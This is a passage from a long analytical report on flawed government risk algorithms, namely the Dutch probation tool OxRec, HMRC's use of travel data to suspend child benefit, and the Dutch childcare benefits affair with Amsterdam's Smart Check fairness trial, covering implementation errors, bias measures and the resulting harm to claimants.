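| Not detained | Non-detained | Detained | Non-detained |

Suppose the man in the example had spent four months in prison instead of 14 and his other answers still added up to zero. With all three faults, the software would have calculated 51% and correctly placed him in the high band. If only the swap had been repaired, it would have calculated 45% and placed him in the medium band. The repair would have introduced this error, because the software was using the right formula for him before.

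Many people could be in his position. In the Swedish data used to build OxRec, 69% of prisoners had been in prison for less than six months. If the Dutch pattern is similar, fixing only the swap would have applied the wrong formula to more detained people than it helped.

It is unclear whether this happened. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), a letter to parliament, State Secretary A.C.L. Rutte wrote that the service had repaired the swap in the autumn of 2025. He did not say whether it had repaired the six-month fault too. He repeated the Inspectorate's remark that this fault had no further consequences, but that was true only while the formulas were swapped. The service kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026. At the 2023–2024 rate, officers would have completed about 3,600 assessments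 a month between the repair and that date.

### Why the faults lasted

The validation study could not have caught these faults, because it tested the formula on research data before the service began using its own software. The Inspectorate found that the service had too few software tests to detect the errors and did not periodically revalidate the tool. No single person or body was responsible for the tool, and knowledge about algorithms was spread across the three organisations.

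A simple test would probably have exposed the swap. A tester could have entered the same person twice, once with a year in prison and once with no detention, and compared both results with the published formula. Probation officers could not easily make this comparison because each case gave them only one result and the screen did not show how much each answer had contributed.

### Removing migration background without retraining the model

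The original Swedish model also used migration background. The probation service left it out because treating people differently by ethnicity would violate Article 1 of the Dutch constitution. The software still needed a value for that variable, so it gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, which was the share of immigrants in the Swedish data (11,410 of 37,100 people).

This method keeps the average right for a population like the Swedish one but gets every individual wrong relative to the original model. If m is 1 for a person with a migration background and 0 for anyone else, and w is the weight, the original model adds w × m to the score. The Dutch software adds w × 0.3075 for everyone, so the error in the score is

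w × (0.3075 − m).

For violent reoffending, the weight is negative, because Fazel and colleagues found that immigrant prisoners in Sweden had a lower risk than other prisoners with the same characteristics. If w were −0.20, an invented figure, the software would subtract about 0.06 from everyone's score. The original model would subtract 0.20 from an immigrant's score and nothing from a non-immigrant's, so the immigrant's score would be 0.14 too high and the non-immigrant's 0.06 too low. A change meant to prevent discrimination would then raise the violence scores of people with a migration background.

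The developers had a reason to consider the constant harmless. The validation study explains that adding the same amount to everyone's score makes no difference once the baseline risk has been recalibrated. This is true of the overall level of the predictions, but recalibration does not restore the difference between the two groups. Nobody tested whether that difference exists among Dutch offenders. If it doesn't, ignoring it did not make the Dutch tool's predictions worse.

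The Inspectorate accepts that there can be good reasons to remove a variable, but objects to the method. The weights in a regression depend on one another, because each measures the effect of one characteristic after allowing for the others. When researchers remove a variable, they normally retrain the model by estimating all the remaining weights again. The service could have had this done during the Dutch validation, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

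Retraining would also have a drawback, because it could make the neighbourhood score a better stand-in for ethnicity even as the predictions became more accurate. If immigrants often live in particular neighbourhoods, the retrained neighbourhood weight may absorb some of the effect of migration background. An agency that retrains a model to remove ethnicity would therefore need to check whether the remaining variables now carry some of its effect.

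In 2020, Professor Gijs van Dijck had already argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, since some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted risk by only 0–2% on average. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both the neighbourhood score and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, and allows such variables only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the predictions. The Inspectorate argued that a variable with a minimal effect is unlikely to meet this condition.

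### Missing illnesses and changed definitions

The original OxRec model also included severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which raises the predicted risk. About 3% of the Swedish prisoners had such an illness. The Dutch validation data had no information on it, so the tool treated everyone as if they did not have one. Probation officers could not enter a diagnosis even if they knew it, so OxRec gave people with these illnesses a risk that was too low.

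According to the Inspectorate, it is normal to set a missing variable to one value for everybody when researchers assess a whole population, but doing so produces errors when an official applies the result to one person. The data was missing from the start, and the developers' workaround became part of a tool for individual decisions, whereas the removal of migration background was a repair that went wrong.

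Eleven of the thirteen inputs were also defined differently in Sweden. For example, the original model counted people as employed if they had paid work for at least four hours a month, while the Dutch version also counts voluntary work and caring for children. A weight based on paid workers may be wrong for this wider group. The researchers who ran the validation study acknowledged that such differences may have made the predictions less accurate, but they chose not to re-estimate the weights because their main aim was to validate the existing tool and recalibration had made the average predictions accurate enough.

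### How often the software gave the wrong band

To measure the combined effect of the software faults and the missing variables, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each combination twice, first with the published formulas, including the Dutch recalibration, and then with the service's version.

| Band in the service's version | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
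|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the underestimates averaged 4.9 percentage points and the overestimates 6.2 points, and some errors in each direction exceeded 15 points. For violent reoffending, the averages were smaller, at 1.0 and 0.8 points respectively, because the swapped formulas for detained and non-detained people are more alike.

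As in the Allegheny study, "correct" means only that the result agrees with the model as designed. The published formula also uses migration background, which the service could not lawfully have used, so some of the differences come from leaving that variable out.

The 21% is a share of possible combinations, not of people, so the share of people placed in the wrong band could be higher or lower. The Inspectorate does not say that it weighted the combinations by how common they are in practice. In a simulation that counts every combination once, women make up half the total, although they made up 6% of the prisoners and 12% of the people on probation in the Dutch validation data.

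The direction of the errors is also less certain than it appears. OxRec has four categories for length of detention, three of which cover six months or more. If all four appear equally often, 75% of the combinations describe someone detained for at least six months, and the swap lowered the estimated risk for these people. This probably explains why the software underestimated the risk of general reoffending in 75% of the simulated combinations. In the Swedish data, only 31% of prisoners had spent that long in prison, and the Dutch service also assesses suspects and people who were never detained. Scores that were too high may therefore have been much more common in real cases than in the simulation.

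In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a member of parliament cited a larger figure, asking about the Inspectorate's conclusion that the risk had been too high or too low in about a quarter of cases. Rutte's successor, Van Bruggen, answered with 21% and 6%. A quarter could be right if it counts everyone with at least one wrong band, since that share must lie between 21% and 27%. But the exchange does not explain where the figure came from, and 21% is better documented.

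### How probation officers used the score

The probation service describes OxRec as a mirror for the officer's own judgement. Officers seldom learn whether the people they assessed reoffended, so they have little chance to correct their forecasts. The service also wanted to protect its advice from gut feeling. Officers could adopt OxRec's risk band or depart from it if they gave reasons, and training materials stated that the tool did not replace their judgement.

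Other training gave the tool more authority. The Inspectorate quotes an internal podcast in which staff heard that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also suggested that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OxRec rated it low should check whether the percentage was one or two points from the medium band and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. A difference of one or two points meant very little, because the software's errors for general reoffending averaged about five points.

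Officers filled in OxRec last and had to give their own final judgement immediately after seeing the result. The Inspectorate saw a risk of anchoring bias, in which people stay too close to the first figure they see. The software automatically copied the percentage and the band into the report for the prosecutor or court, so officers who disagreed with them could not leave them out.

The Inspectorate interviewed five probation officers. Officers reported that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment in the final judgement, that they needed to think and justify less when using it, and that it could be decisive in cases of doubt. Some also said they still had to justify their assessment fully and could depart from the tool. The interviews show that these practices existed, but five are too few to show how common they were.

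In 2023 and 2024, officers' final judgements matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases, although many officers might have reached the same judgement without it. In a 2021 VU Amsterdam study cited by the Inspectorate, the OxRec score and criminal history had the strongest influence on officers' final judgements, and the score was the most important factor for violent reoffending. The researchers did not consider the score decisive, and their analysis does not establish how often officers followed it and how often they agreed with it because both relied on the same facts.

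The swapped formulas alone do not show automation bias, since officers had no particular reason to doubt the scores. OxRec's failure to account for severe mental illness is different, because an officer who knew that a client had psychosis could have raised the estimate, but only if the officer also knew that the tool ignored the diagnosis. The form included a question about mental health problems, which may have given the impression that the diagnosis had been taken into account. The Inspectorate concluded that staff did not learn enough about how OxRec worked to judge when it was less reliable.

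Officers could also misread a correct result. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the service used three additional tools. One, STATIC-99R, puts a person in the high band if their reoffending risk is at least 19.6%, whereas OxRec requires more than 50% for general reoffending and 30% for violent reoffending. Officers saw the points for each STATIC-99R question and the resulting band, but not the percentage, so they could easily assume that "high" meant the same in each tool. The Inspectorate found no faults in the calculation of these three scores, and officers' judgements matched them in 82.1% of cases.

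### The unknown effect on advice and sentences

The Inspectorate did not study how much the wrong scores changed probation advice or how prosecutors and courts used that advice. It did find 97 published judgments that mentioned OxRec's estimate of general reoffending, but only some Dutch judgments are published. A mention doesn't show that the score changed the sentence, which also depends on the offence and the person's circumstances.

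In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), Van Bruggen answered that there were no known cases in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to an unjustifiably heavier punishment. This is weak reassurance, because nobody had recalculated the scores in real cases and traced what happened next. Rutte and Van Bruggen both said it was impossible to establish afterwards whether officers would have advised differently, since their advice always rested on human judgement.

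That is probably right for any one defendant, but researchers may still be able to estimate the average effect. If the service has kept the answers that officers entered, researchers could recalculate each person's correct score, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did in Allegheny County. They could then compare the advice for people with the same correct score whose displayed scores contained different errors. The comparison would need care because the swap's effect on a person's score depended on their detention, which could itself influence the advice. The incorrect drug weight poses a similar problem because it affected only people who misused drugs.

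### The pause in 2026

The Inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. It thought it logical to repair the faults as soon as possible and to suspend OxRec if repairs would take long, but it had not studied how a suspension would affect the service's work. The service warned that the practical consequences would be severe.

The service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day Rutte sent the Inspectorate's report to parliament. When asked why it had not done so sooner, Van Bruggen said the service first had to agree on new working methods with its many staff to protect the quality of its advice. At the 2023–2024 rate, officers would have completed about 25,000 assessments between July and the pause, some of them after the swap was repaired.

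During the pause, officers still estimate the risk of reoffending from the structured questionnaire, and measures such as review by a colleague replace the comparison with OxRec. The ministry says the service intends to bring the tool back after verifying the whole software implementation and making the other improvements. The service is also examining whether using the neighbourhood score and income is discriminatory. Van Bruggen said it would remove variables only if they led to unjustified distinctions. If it removes any, it will again have to choose between retraining the model and replacing them with a constant.

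The service had argued that OxRec was not an AI system, but the Inspectorate considers it a high-risk one under the EU's AI Act. In March 2026, Van Bruggen expected to update parliament on the improvements that autumn.

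## Child benefit stopped on travel data by the British tax authority

In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, suspended child benefit for 23,794 claimants because flight data suggested they had moved abroad. At least 59% of them were still eligible. HMRC had tested the data in a pilot the year before, but, as with OxRec in the Netherlands, what it later used differed from what it had tested. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, traces the cases from the data match to the final decision in its investigation *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

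### What the travel data left out

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK and be responsible for a child under 16, or for a 16- to 19-year-old in school-level education or training. HMRC estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years if a family emigrates without reporting it.

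The Home Office, the interior ministry, holds passenger details that airlines and other operators collect before each international journey. HMRC sent it claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers, and the Home Office told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

These records show who intended to travel, so someone who cancels shortly before the flight may still appear to have left. The UK does not currently collect border control data when people leave, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold the border control data on arrivals. The pilot and the first rollout also used only flight data, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

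Northern Ireland had a particular problem because of its open land border. Suppose a woman flies from Belfast to Spain for a week, returns on a flight to Dublin and takes the bus home. The data show her leaving the UK but not coming back, so after 12 weeks she appears to have emigrated.

The Home Office advised HMRC that it could not use the data alone to determine where someone lived. A match was only a starting point for further enquiries.

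### The 2024 pilot

HMRC ran the pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, about 2% of the sample. HMRC removed 79 of them after simple checks showed, for example, that the claimant had died or was a Crown servant working abroad.

Experienced staff then searched the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax from wages, for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK. This took some judgement, because company directors and employees of international firms can appear on a British payroll while living abroad, and occupational pensions appear in the same records as wages. The search also could not help self-employed people, whom PAYE does not cover. The search removed 527 claimants, or 12% of the original matches.

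HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claims and suspended payments immediately. It judged 2,245 of these claimants (61%) ineligible. The share was 54% of the matches investigated when the people removed by the payroll check are included. HMRC's other child benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about 50% of cases, so the travel data looked like a good way to choose whom to investigate.

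The other 1,411 claimants, 39% of those whose payments HMRC suspended, were eligible. HMRC nevertheless took the 61% as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments before asking questions. That rate depended on the payroll check, which HMRC then removed from the early part of the process.

### Three changes before the rollout

HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. It had planned to use tax credits staff with compliance experience, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead. The change addressed a staffing problem rather than an error in the pilot, and it removed the main protection against wrong matches. However, in *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a written answer to an MP, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson said that the purpose had been to streamline the process.

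HMRC also rewrote its letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Under the Withdrawal Agreement, the treaty on Britain's departure from the EU, some people keep their right to child benefit after moving to Europe. The pilot had shown that HMRC was not collecting enough information to confirm their claims, and the new letter was meant to fix this. It had 14 pages and 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC sent it to every claimant matched to a trip to the EEA, whatever their nationality, without testing it or consulting its own customer service specialists. The new letter therefore made it harder for people who had only been on holiday to prove they were eligible. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many people received this letter, but believes they were the majority.

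The third change was accidental. The pilot looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office's matching for the rollout covered five years. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. A couple who spent the winter of 2021 abroad and had a baby in Britain in 2024 could therefore lose their benefit over a trip taken before the child was born. The payroll check might have caught some of these cases, so moving it made the mistake more harmful.

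Staff agreed the changes to the payroll check and the letter at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risks. In June, HMRC asked the cross-government board that oversees such data sharing to support a wider rollout, citing the pilot's results. The board did not know that HMRC had already decided to change the process. HMRC considered the changes an internal matter, and the board's remit did not cover the details of enquiries. The board told the auditors that it expects to hear about major changes, and it now asks agencies to declare them every year.

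### The first rollout

HMRC opened 200 to 450 enquiries a week in August and early September 2025, then 1,438 in the week of 15 September and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. As in the pilot, it suspended payments when it opened an enquiry. Claimants had a month to send return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from their doctor, or to complete the longer form if they had travelled to the EEA. Much as under Robodebt, they had to prove things that HMRC could often have checked itself.

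HMRC made its first decisions on eligibility in October, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), to Parliament's Treasury Committee. It had already opened nearly 6,000 enquiries by 28 September, so it was expanding the new process quickly before it had any results.

The clearest warning was a rise in the phone calls HMRC handled, from a number equal to 4% of active enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. Complaints did not rise, but HMRC tracked them only for child benefit as a whole. It recognised around mid-October that it needed to act, yet it made more new suspensions in the week of 20 October than in any other. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

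HMRC told the auditors that it did not automate these decisions and that staff suspended each payment manually. But staff did this without checking payroll records, which were often the best evidence against a wrong match. It is hard to accuse them of automation bias, because the process kept that evidence from them. The failure is closer to that of Skitka's students, who followed false instructions without looking at the gauges, although in this case HMRC had decided in advance that nobody should check the payroll records until the end of the process.

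### Why the reported error rate kept changing

In January 2026, HMRC said that it had reinstated payments in 17,048 of the 23,794 cases, or just over 71%, as reported in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. The headline of GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* treated all of them as legitimate claimants. Later figures were very different:

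| Figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in January 2026 | 17,048 | 1,109 | 5,637 |
| December 2025, as later revised | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reported in March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| Audit, as of April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| As of 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

Part of the difference was a recording error. HMRC had wrongly included cases that it had screened but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises a letter from Marks.

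Two sets of figures for November suggest how large the error was. At the time, Tomlinson (2025) told Parliament that HMRC had confirmed 14,994 claimants as eligible, leaving 7,781 cases undecided. The revised figures are 10,800 eligible and 12,000 undecided, while the number of ineligible claimants stayed at about 1,000. The revision moved about 4,200 cases from eligible to undecided. That would happen if HMRC had counted unopened cases as eligible and then calculated the number undecided by subtraction.

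The rest of the change came from the order in which HMRC closed cases. People who still lived in the UK had a strong reason to reply quickly, and the payroll check and telephone calls settled many of their cases within weeks. People who had emigrated were less likely to reply. According to the revised figures, HMRC had decided 13,800 cases by December and found 8% of the claimants ineligible. Civil Service World reports that Marks said in January that the people in the open cases had not responded and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. As HMRC closed these cases, the share of decided cases in which it found the claimant ineligible rose to 41% in February.

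The 40% in Marks's March letter and the 38% in the audit differ mainly because of appeals. By April, HMRC had reopened 507 cases that it had judged ineligible, and the auditors counted these as undecided. Counting them as ineligible gives 9,517 ineligible claimants, or 40%. By late July, after HMRC had reversed some decisions, the figure was 39%.

Another published number is too low. When the National Audit Office released the report, it said HMRC had suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants without warning. This seems to leave out the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC restored after a payroll check, and to count only the 8,829 whom it confirmed as eligible by other means. HMRC had suspended payments to both groups, so the total was more than 14,000.

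None of these percentages is a fraud rate. The ineligible group includes people who forgot to report a move, and HMRC has no breakdown of fraud and error for them, according to Tomlinson. It also includes people who never answered the letter, some of whom may have been eligible.

### Comparing the rollout with the pilot

The pilot's 61% and the rollout's 38% have different denominators. In the pilot, HMRC removed people with payroll evidence before it opened enquiries, so they do not count in the 61%. In the rollout, it opened enquiries into everyone and applied a simplified payroll check afterwards. The auditors therefore used all the matches that HMRC investigated:

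| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed after a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The payroll check removed 13% of the pilot cases that remained after the simpler checks had removed 79 matches, or 12% of all pilot cases.

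Leaving the 5,327 payroll cases out of the same figures allows a comparison on the pilot's original basis. Of the remaining 18,467 enquiries in the rollout, 49% ended in a finding of ineligibility. The timing of the payroll check therefore explains the gap between 38% and 49%, but not the gap between 49% and 61%.

HMRC attributes the lower rate to its decision in October to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably made eligibility easier to establish. HMRC also said that the simplified payroll check was less robust than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant. If these fixes explain the lower rate, they have probably introduced omission errors, with some families who live abroad still receiving child benefit.

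The longer travel window may also have contributed by adding old absences that no longer mattered. If so, the match itself had become less precise, and the telephone calls helped HMRC reach the right answer. The published figures do not separate these explanations. The pilot's 61% is also an imperfect standard, because during the pilot HMRC also stopped payments to people who did not reply.

The match performed particularly badly in Northern Ireland. Marks reports that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there were eligible, so only about 10% of the suspensions were right. Tomlinson had said in January that there were 346 Northern Ireland cases. The review that reduced the figure of 17,048 also corrected this number.

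Moving the payroll check harmed many people, but it does not account for most of the wrongful suspensions. Applying the simplified check at the start would have spared the 5,327 people whose payments HMRC later restored that way. Some of the other 8,829 might also have passed, since they may have called or sent documents before anyone looked at their payroll records. Tomlinson said in January that HMRC could not fully separate the two groups. But self-employed people and parents without paid work would still have lost their payments, as they did in the pilot, because HMRC had decided before the pilot began to suspend payments first and ask for evidence afterwards.

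### The repairs and the second rollout

HMRC trained the temporary staff to do the simplified payroll check and restored 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November. It also set up a dedicated telephone team, apologised, gave claimants four more weeks to respond and offered compensation. By the end of December, it had settled 93% of the cases in which it confirmed the claimant was eligible.

HMRC backdated the payments, but a delay can still cause hardship for a family that depends on the money. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so a six-week suspension withholds about £270. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long claimants waited on average.

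By April 2026 HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, about £63 each on average. HMRC cited this low total and the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. Neither measures harm well, because claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive compensation, and many who had already spent weeks collecting documents may not have wanted to start another claim.

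The second rollout began in March 2026. HMRC now gives claimants a month to send evidence before it suspends payments, and another month after a suspension before it makes a final decision. It does the payroll check first and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four. It sends the 73-question form only to people whose first reply suggests that the Withdrawal Agreement may apply to them, which solves the problem that led to the longer letter without burdening everyone else. HMRC also removes cases where the child was born after the absence, and the Home Office includes ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys in its matching.

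Some of these fixes have drawbacks. Giving people a month to reply means HMRC pays ineligible claimants for longer, although it can try to recover the money. HMRC also no longer investigates matches in which a Northern Ireland claimant travelled to Ireland. This avoids many false flags, but HMRC will need another way to find families who have moved across the border.

HMRC at first opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. It raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries. At 100 a week it would have opened fewer than 2,000, so the weekly number must have risen well above 100 by the summer. Marks wrote in September that the work had moved into "controlled business-as-usual".

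HMRC had closed only about 650 of the new cases by late July, and almost half of those claimants were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and concludes that the work continues to find many ineligible claims. But in the second rollout, HMRC removes people with payroll evidence before opening an enquiry. Excluding such people, the first rollout's rate was also about half, so the higher rate does not yet show that HMRC is choosing cases better. An improvement may still appear, because ineligible cases took longer to close in the first rollout and the early results may therefore understate the final rate.

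### Savings and the response in Parliament

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had expected £128 million in the first year, from 20,475 ineligible claims. The estimate is gross, and HMRC has not yet calculated the cost of fixing the problems.

The £60 million comes from about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. At 2026–27 rates, that equals more than two and a half years of payments for two children. Much of the total is therefore probably payments that HMRC assumes it would otherwise have kept making. The estimate would be too high if many of these families would soon have reported their move, or if some people who did not reply were eligible.

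The auditors concluded that the experience should not deter HMRC from using data in new ways. They recommended that it reassess the risks whenever it cannot find the staff it planned to use, decide how much risk to eligible claimants it will accept, and monitor claimants' experience as well as savings. There is a good case for continuing, because even in the first rollout the match helped HMRC find thousands of payments it should not have been making. Most of the harm to eligible families came from how HMRC acted on a match, and it could investigate the same matches before stopping anyone's money.

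MPs have been more critical. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, called the rollout "cavalier" (Dunton, 2025, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*). The Public Accounts Committee, which examines value for money in government, opened its own inquiry and took written evidence until 3 July 2026. The inquiry will examine how government can manage the risks of trying new methods against fraud and error (Public Accounts Committee, 2026, *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*).

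HMRC remains under pressure to reduce overpayments. In November 2026, the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) reported that the government's chief auditor had again qualified his opinion on HMRC's accounts, partly because of an estimated £270 million of fraud and error in child benefit.

Marks accepted all the auditors' recommendations in his September letter. He also expected the five-year savings to fall below the original estimate of about £350 million. To limit the shortfall, HMRC is considering a longer period for identifying people who may have left the country. This time it would exclude absences that ended before the child benefit award began, such as trips taken before a child was born, and try to avoid investigating the same person twice. But a longer period also gives more chances for a cancelled flight or an unrecorded return to produce a false match.

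## From the Dutch childcare benefits affair to Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

HMRC repaired its own process within about a year, but in the Netherlands a series of corrections by different public bodies ran from 2013 to 2023. The national tax authority tightened its checks on benefits after a fraud, which led to false accusations against tens of thousands of parents. The state then set up a compensation scheme that had its own problems. Meanwhile, Amsterdam designed a model for checking welfare applications, aiming to avoid the same injustice. The city found a bias in the model and corrected it, then found a different bias when it tried the corrected model on new applicants.

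### The fraud alarm and stricter checks

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of a family's childcare costs, and the parents pay the rest. The tax authority paid in advance, based on what parents expected to earn and spend, and checked the details later. This got money to families quickly but made fraud easier. In 2013, Dutch media reported that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claim rent and healthcare benefits, and leave again. Parliament demanded tougher checks.

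The tax authority set up a team to look for dishonest childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the authority could stop the benefit of every parent who used it, before anyone had established what a particular parent had done.

The authority also used a risk model to select individual applications. The model learned from applications that officials had earlier judged correct or incorrect, and officials manually reviewed the new applications with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory.

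The reviewing official did not see why the model had selected an application. A high score might reflect an unusual number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality, and the official could not tell which, so could not discount the effect of nationality. This design encourages automation bias, since the selection itself can look like evidence. The design alone does not show how often reviewers followed a wrong flag.

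### What the model caused and what the law caused

The affair was ruinous for families mainly because of the repayment rule. Suppose a parent had childcare costs of €10,000, received €9,000 in benefit and had to pay the other €1,000 herself, but could prove she had paid only €800. Under a proportional rule, she would have had to repay a few hundred euros at most. The tax authority instead reclaimed the full €9,000, because it read the law as giving no benefit to a parent who had not paid her whole share. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, supported this reading until October 2019. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents whom it labelled deliberate or grossly negligent.

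Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested civil servants a few weeks later, and the affair seems to have made these officials warier of algorithms.

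Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives an algorithm a leading role in the affair. This fairly describes how the authority chose many of the people it examined, and using nationality made that selection discriminatory. But the model did not set the size of the debts, and the team that stopped payments to whole agencies did not need a risk score to do so. Without nationality as an input, the model would still have sent parents into a system that turned a small shortfall into a debt of thousands of euros. A proportional repayment rule would not have stopped the model from treating foreign parents unequally, but it would have made wrong decisions far less expensive for them.

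### A compensation scheme with its own errors

In December 2020, the government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. This flat sum didn't require a long calculation of each family's losses, but it gave the same initial amount to a parent who had repaid a few thousand euros and to one who had repaid €60,000 and lost her home. Parents with larger losses had to go through a further assessment, and many waited years.

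The promise also attracted far more applications than the agency could handle. Almost 70,000 parents had applied by the end of 2023, and by 2025 the agency had recognised more than half of them as victims. Officials had to examine every file to identify the victims, so the parents who had suffered most waited in the same queue as parents the affair had not harmed. The agency regularly missed its legal deadlines.

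### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Public bodies also produced guidance to prevent a repetition. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) lists some of it, including a handbook on non-discrimination that the interior ministry commissioned in 2021 and Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* of 2022. Testing for discrimination is difficult because an agency needs to know people's nationality or ethnicity to see whether its tool treats them differently. Adviescommissie Analytics' *Advies Dienst Toeslagen*, written for the national benefits agency, considers when such a test justifies using protected personal data.

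Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, a caseworker checked each welfare application for irregularities and could send it to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

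Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns a separate curve for each input, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and adds up the contributions. With 15 inputs, the basic form is

score = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

which the model then converts into a probability. An official can read off how much each input contributed, something that neither the reviewers of childcare benefits nor the Dutch probation officers who used OxRec could do. Smart Check flagged applications with a risk above 0.56.

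The inputs included earlier benefits, total assets, and the number of addresses the applicant had on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. It removed age after objections from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform.

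The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It therefore learned which applicants earlier officials had thought worth investigating, which is not quite the same as which applications were wrong. The city acknowledged that the labels in this training data depended partly on subjective interpretation.

### The bias in the first version

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality had been removed from the inputs, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

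How serious a bias looks depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of sound applications (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
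| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The city chose the second measure, so that the same share of each group would be investigated needlessly. Meeting this standard can still leave people with sound applications facing unequal risks. The figures in the table imply that staff had judged 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating, so 53% and 40% were sound. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applications in each group, the city would have met its standard. But a Dutch person with a sound application would have had a 28% chance of being flagged (15 out of 53), and a non-Dutch person a 37% chance (15 out of 40).

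No choice of measure avoids the problem entirely. When one group's applications are wrong more often than another's, a model with the same false positive rate in both groups that also catches the same share of wrong applications must have different precision in each. An agency could equalise the false positive rate and precision by accepting that it catches a larger share of the errors in one group. Lighthouse Reports' conclusion that reducing one kind of bias always increases another is therefore slightly too strong, although the trade-off did appear in Amsterdam.

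### How reweighting works

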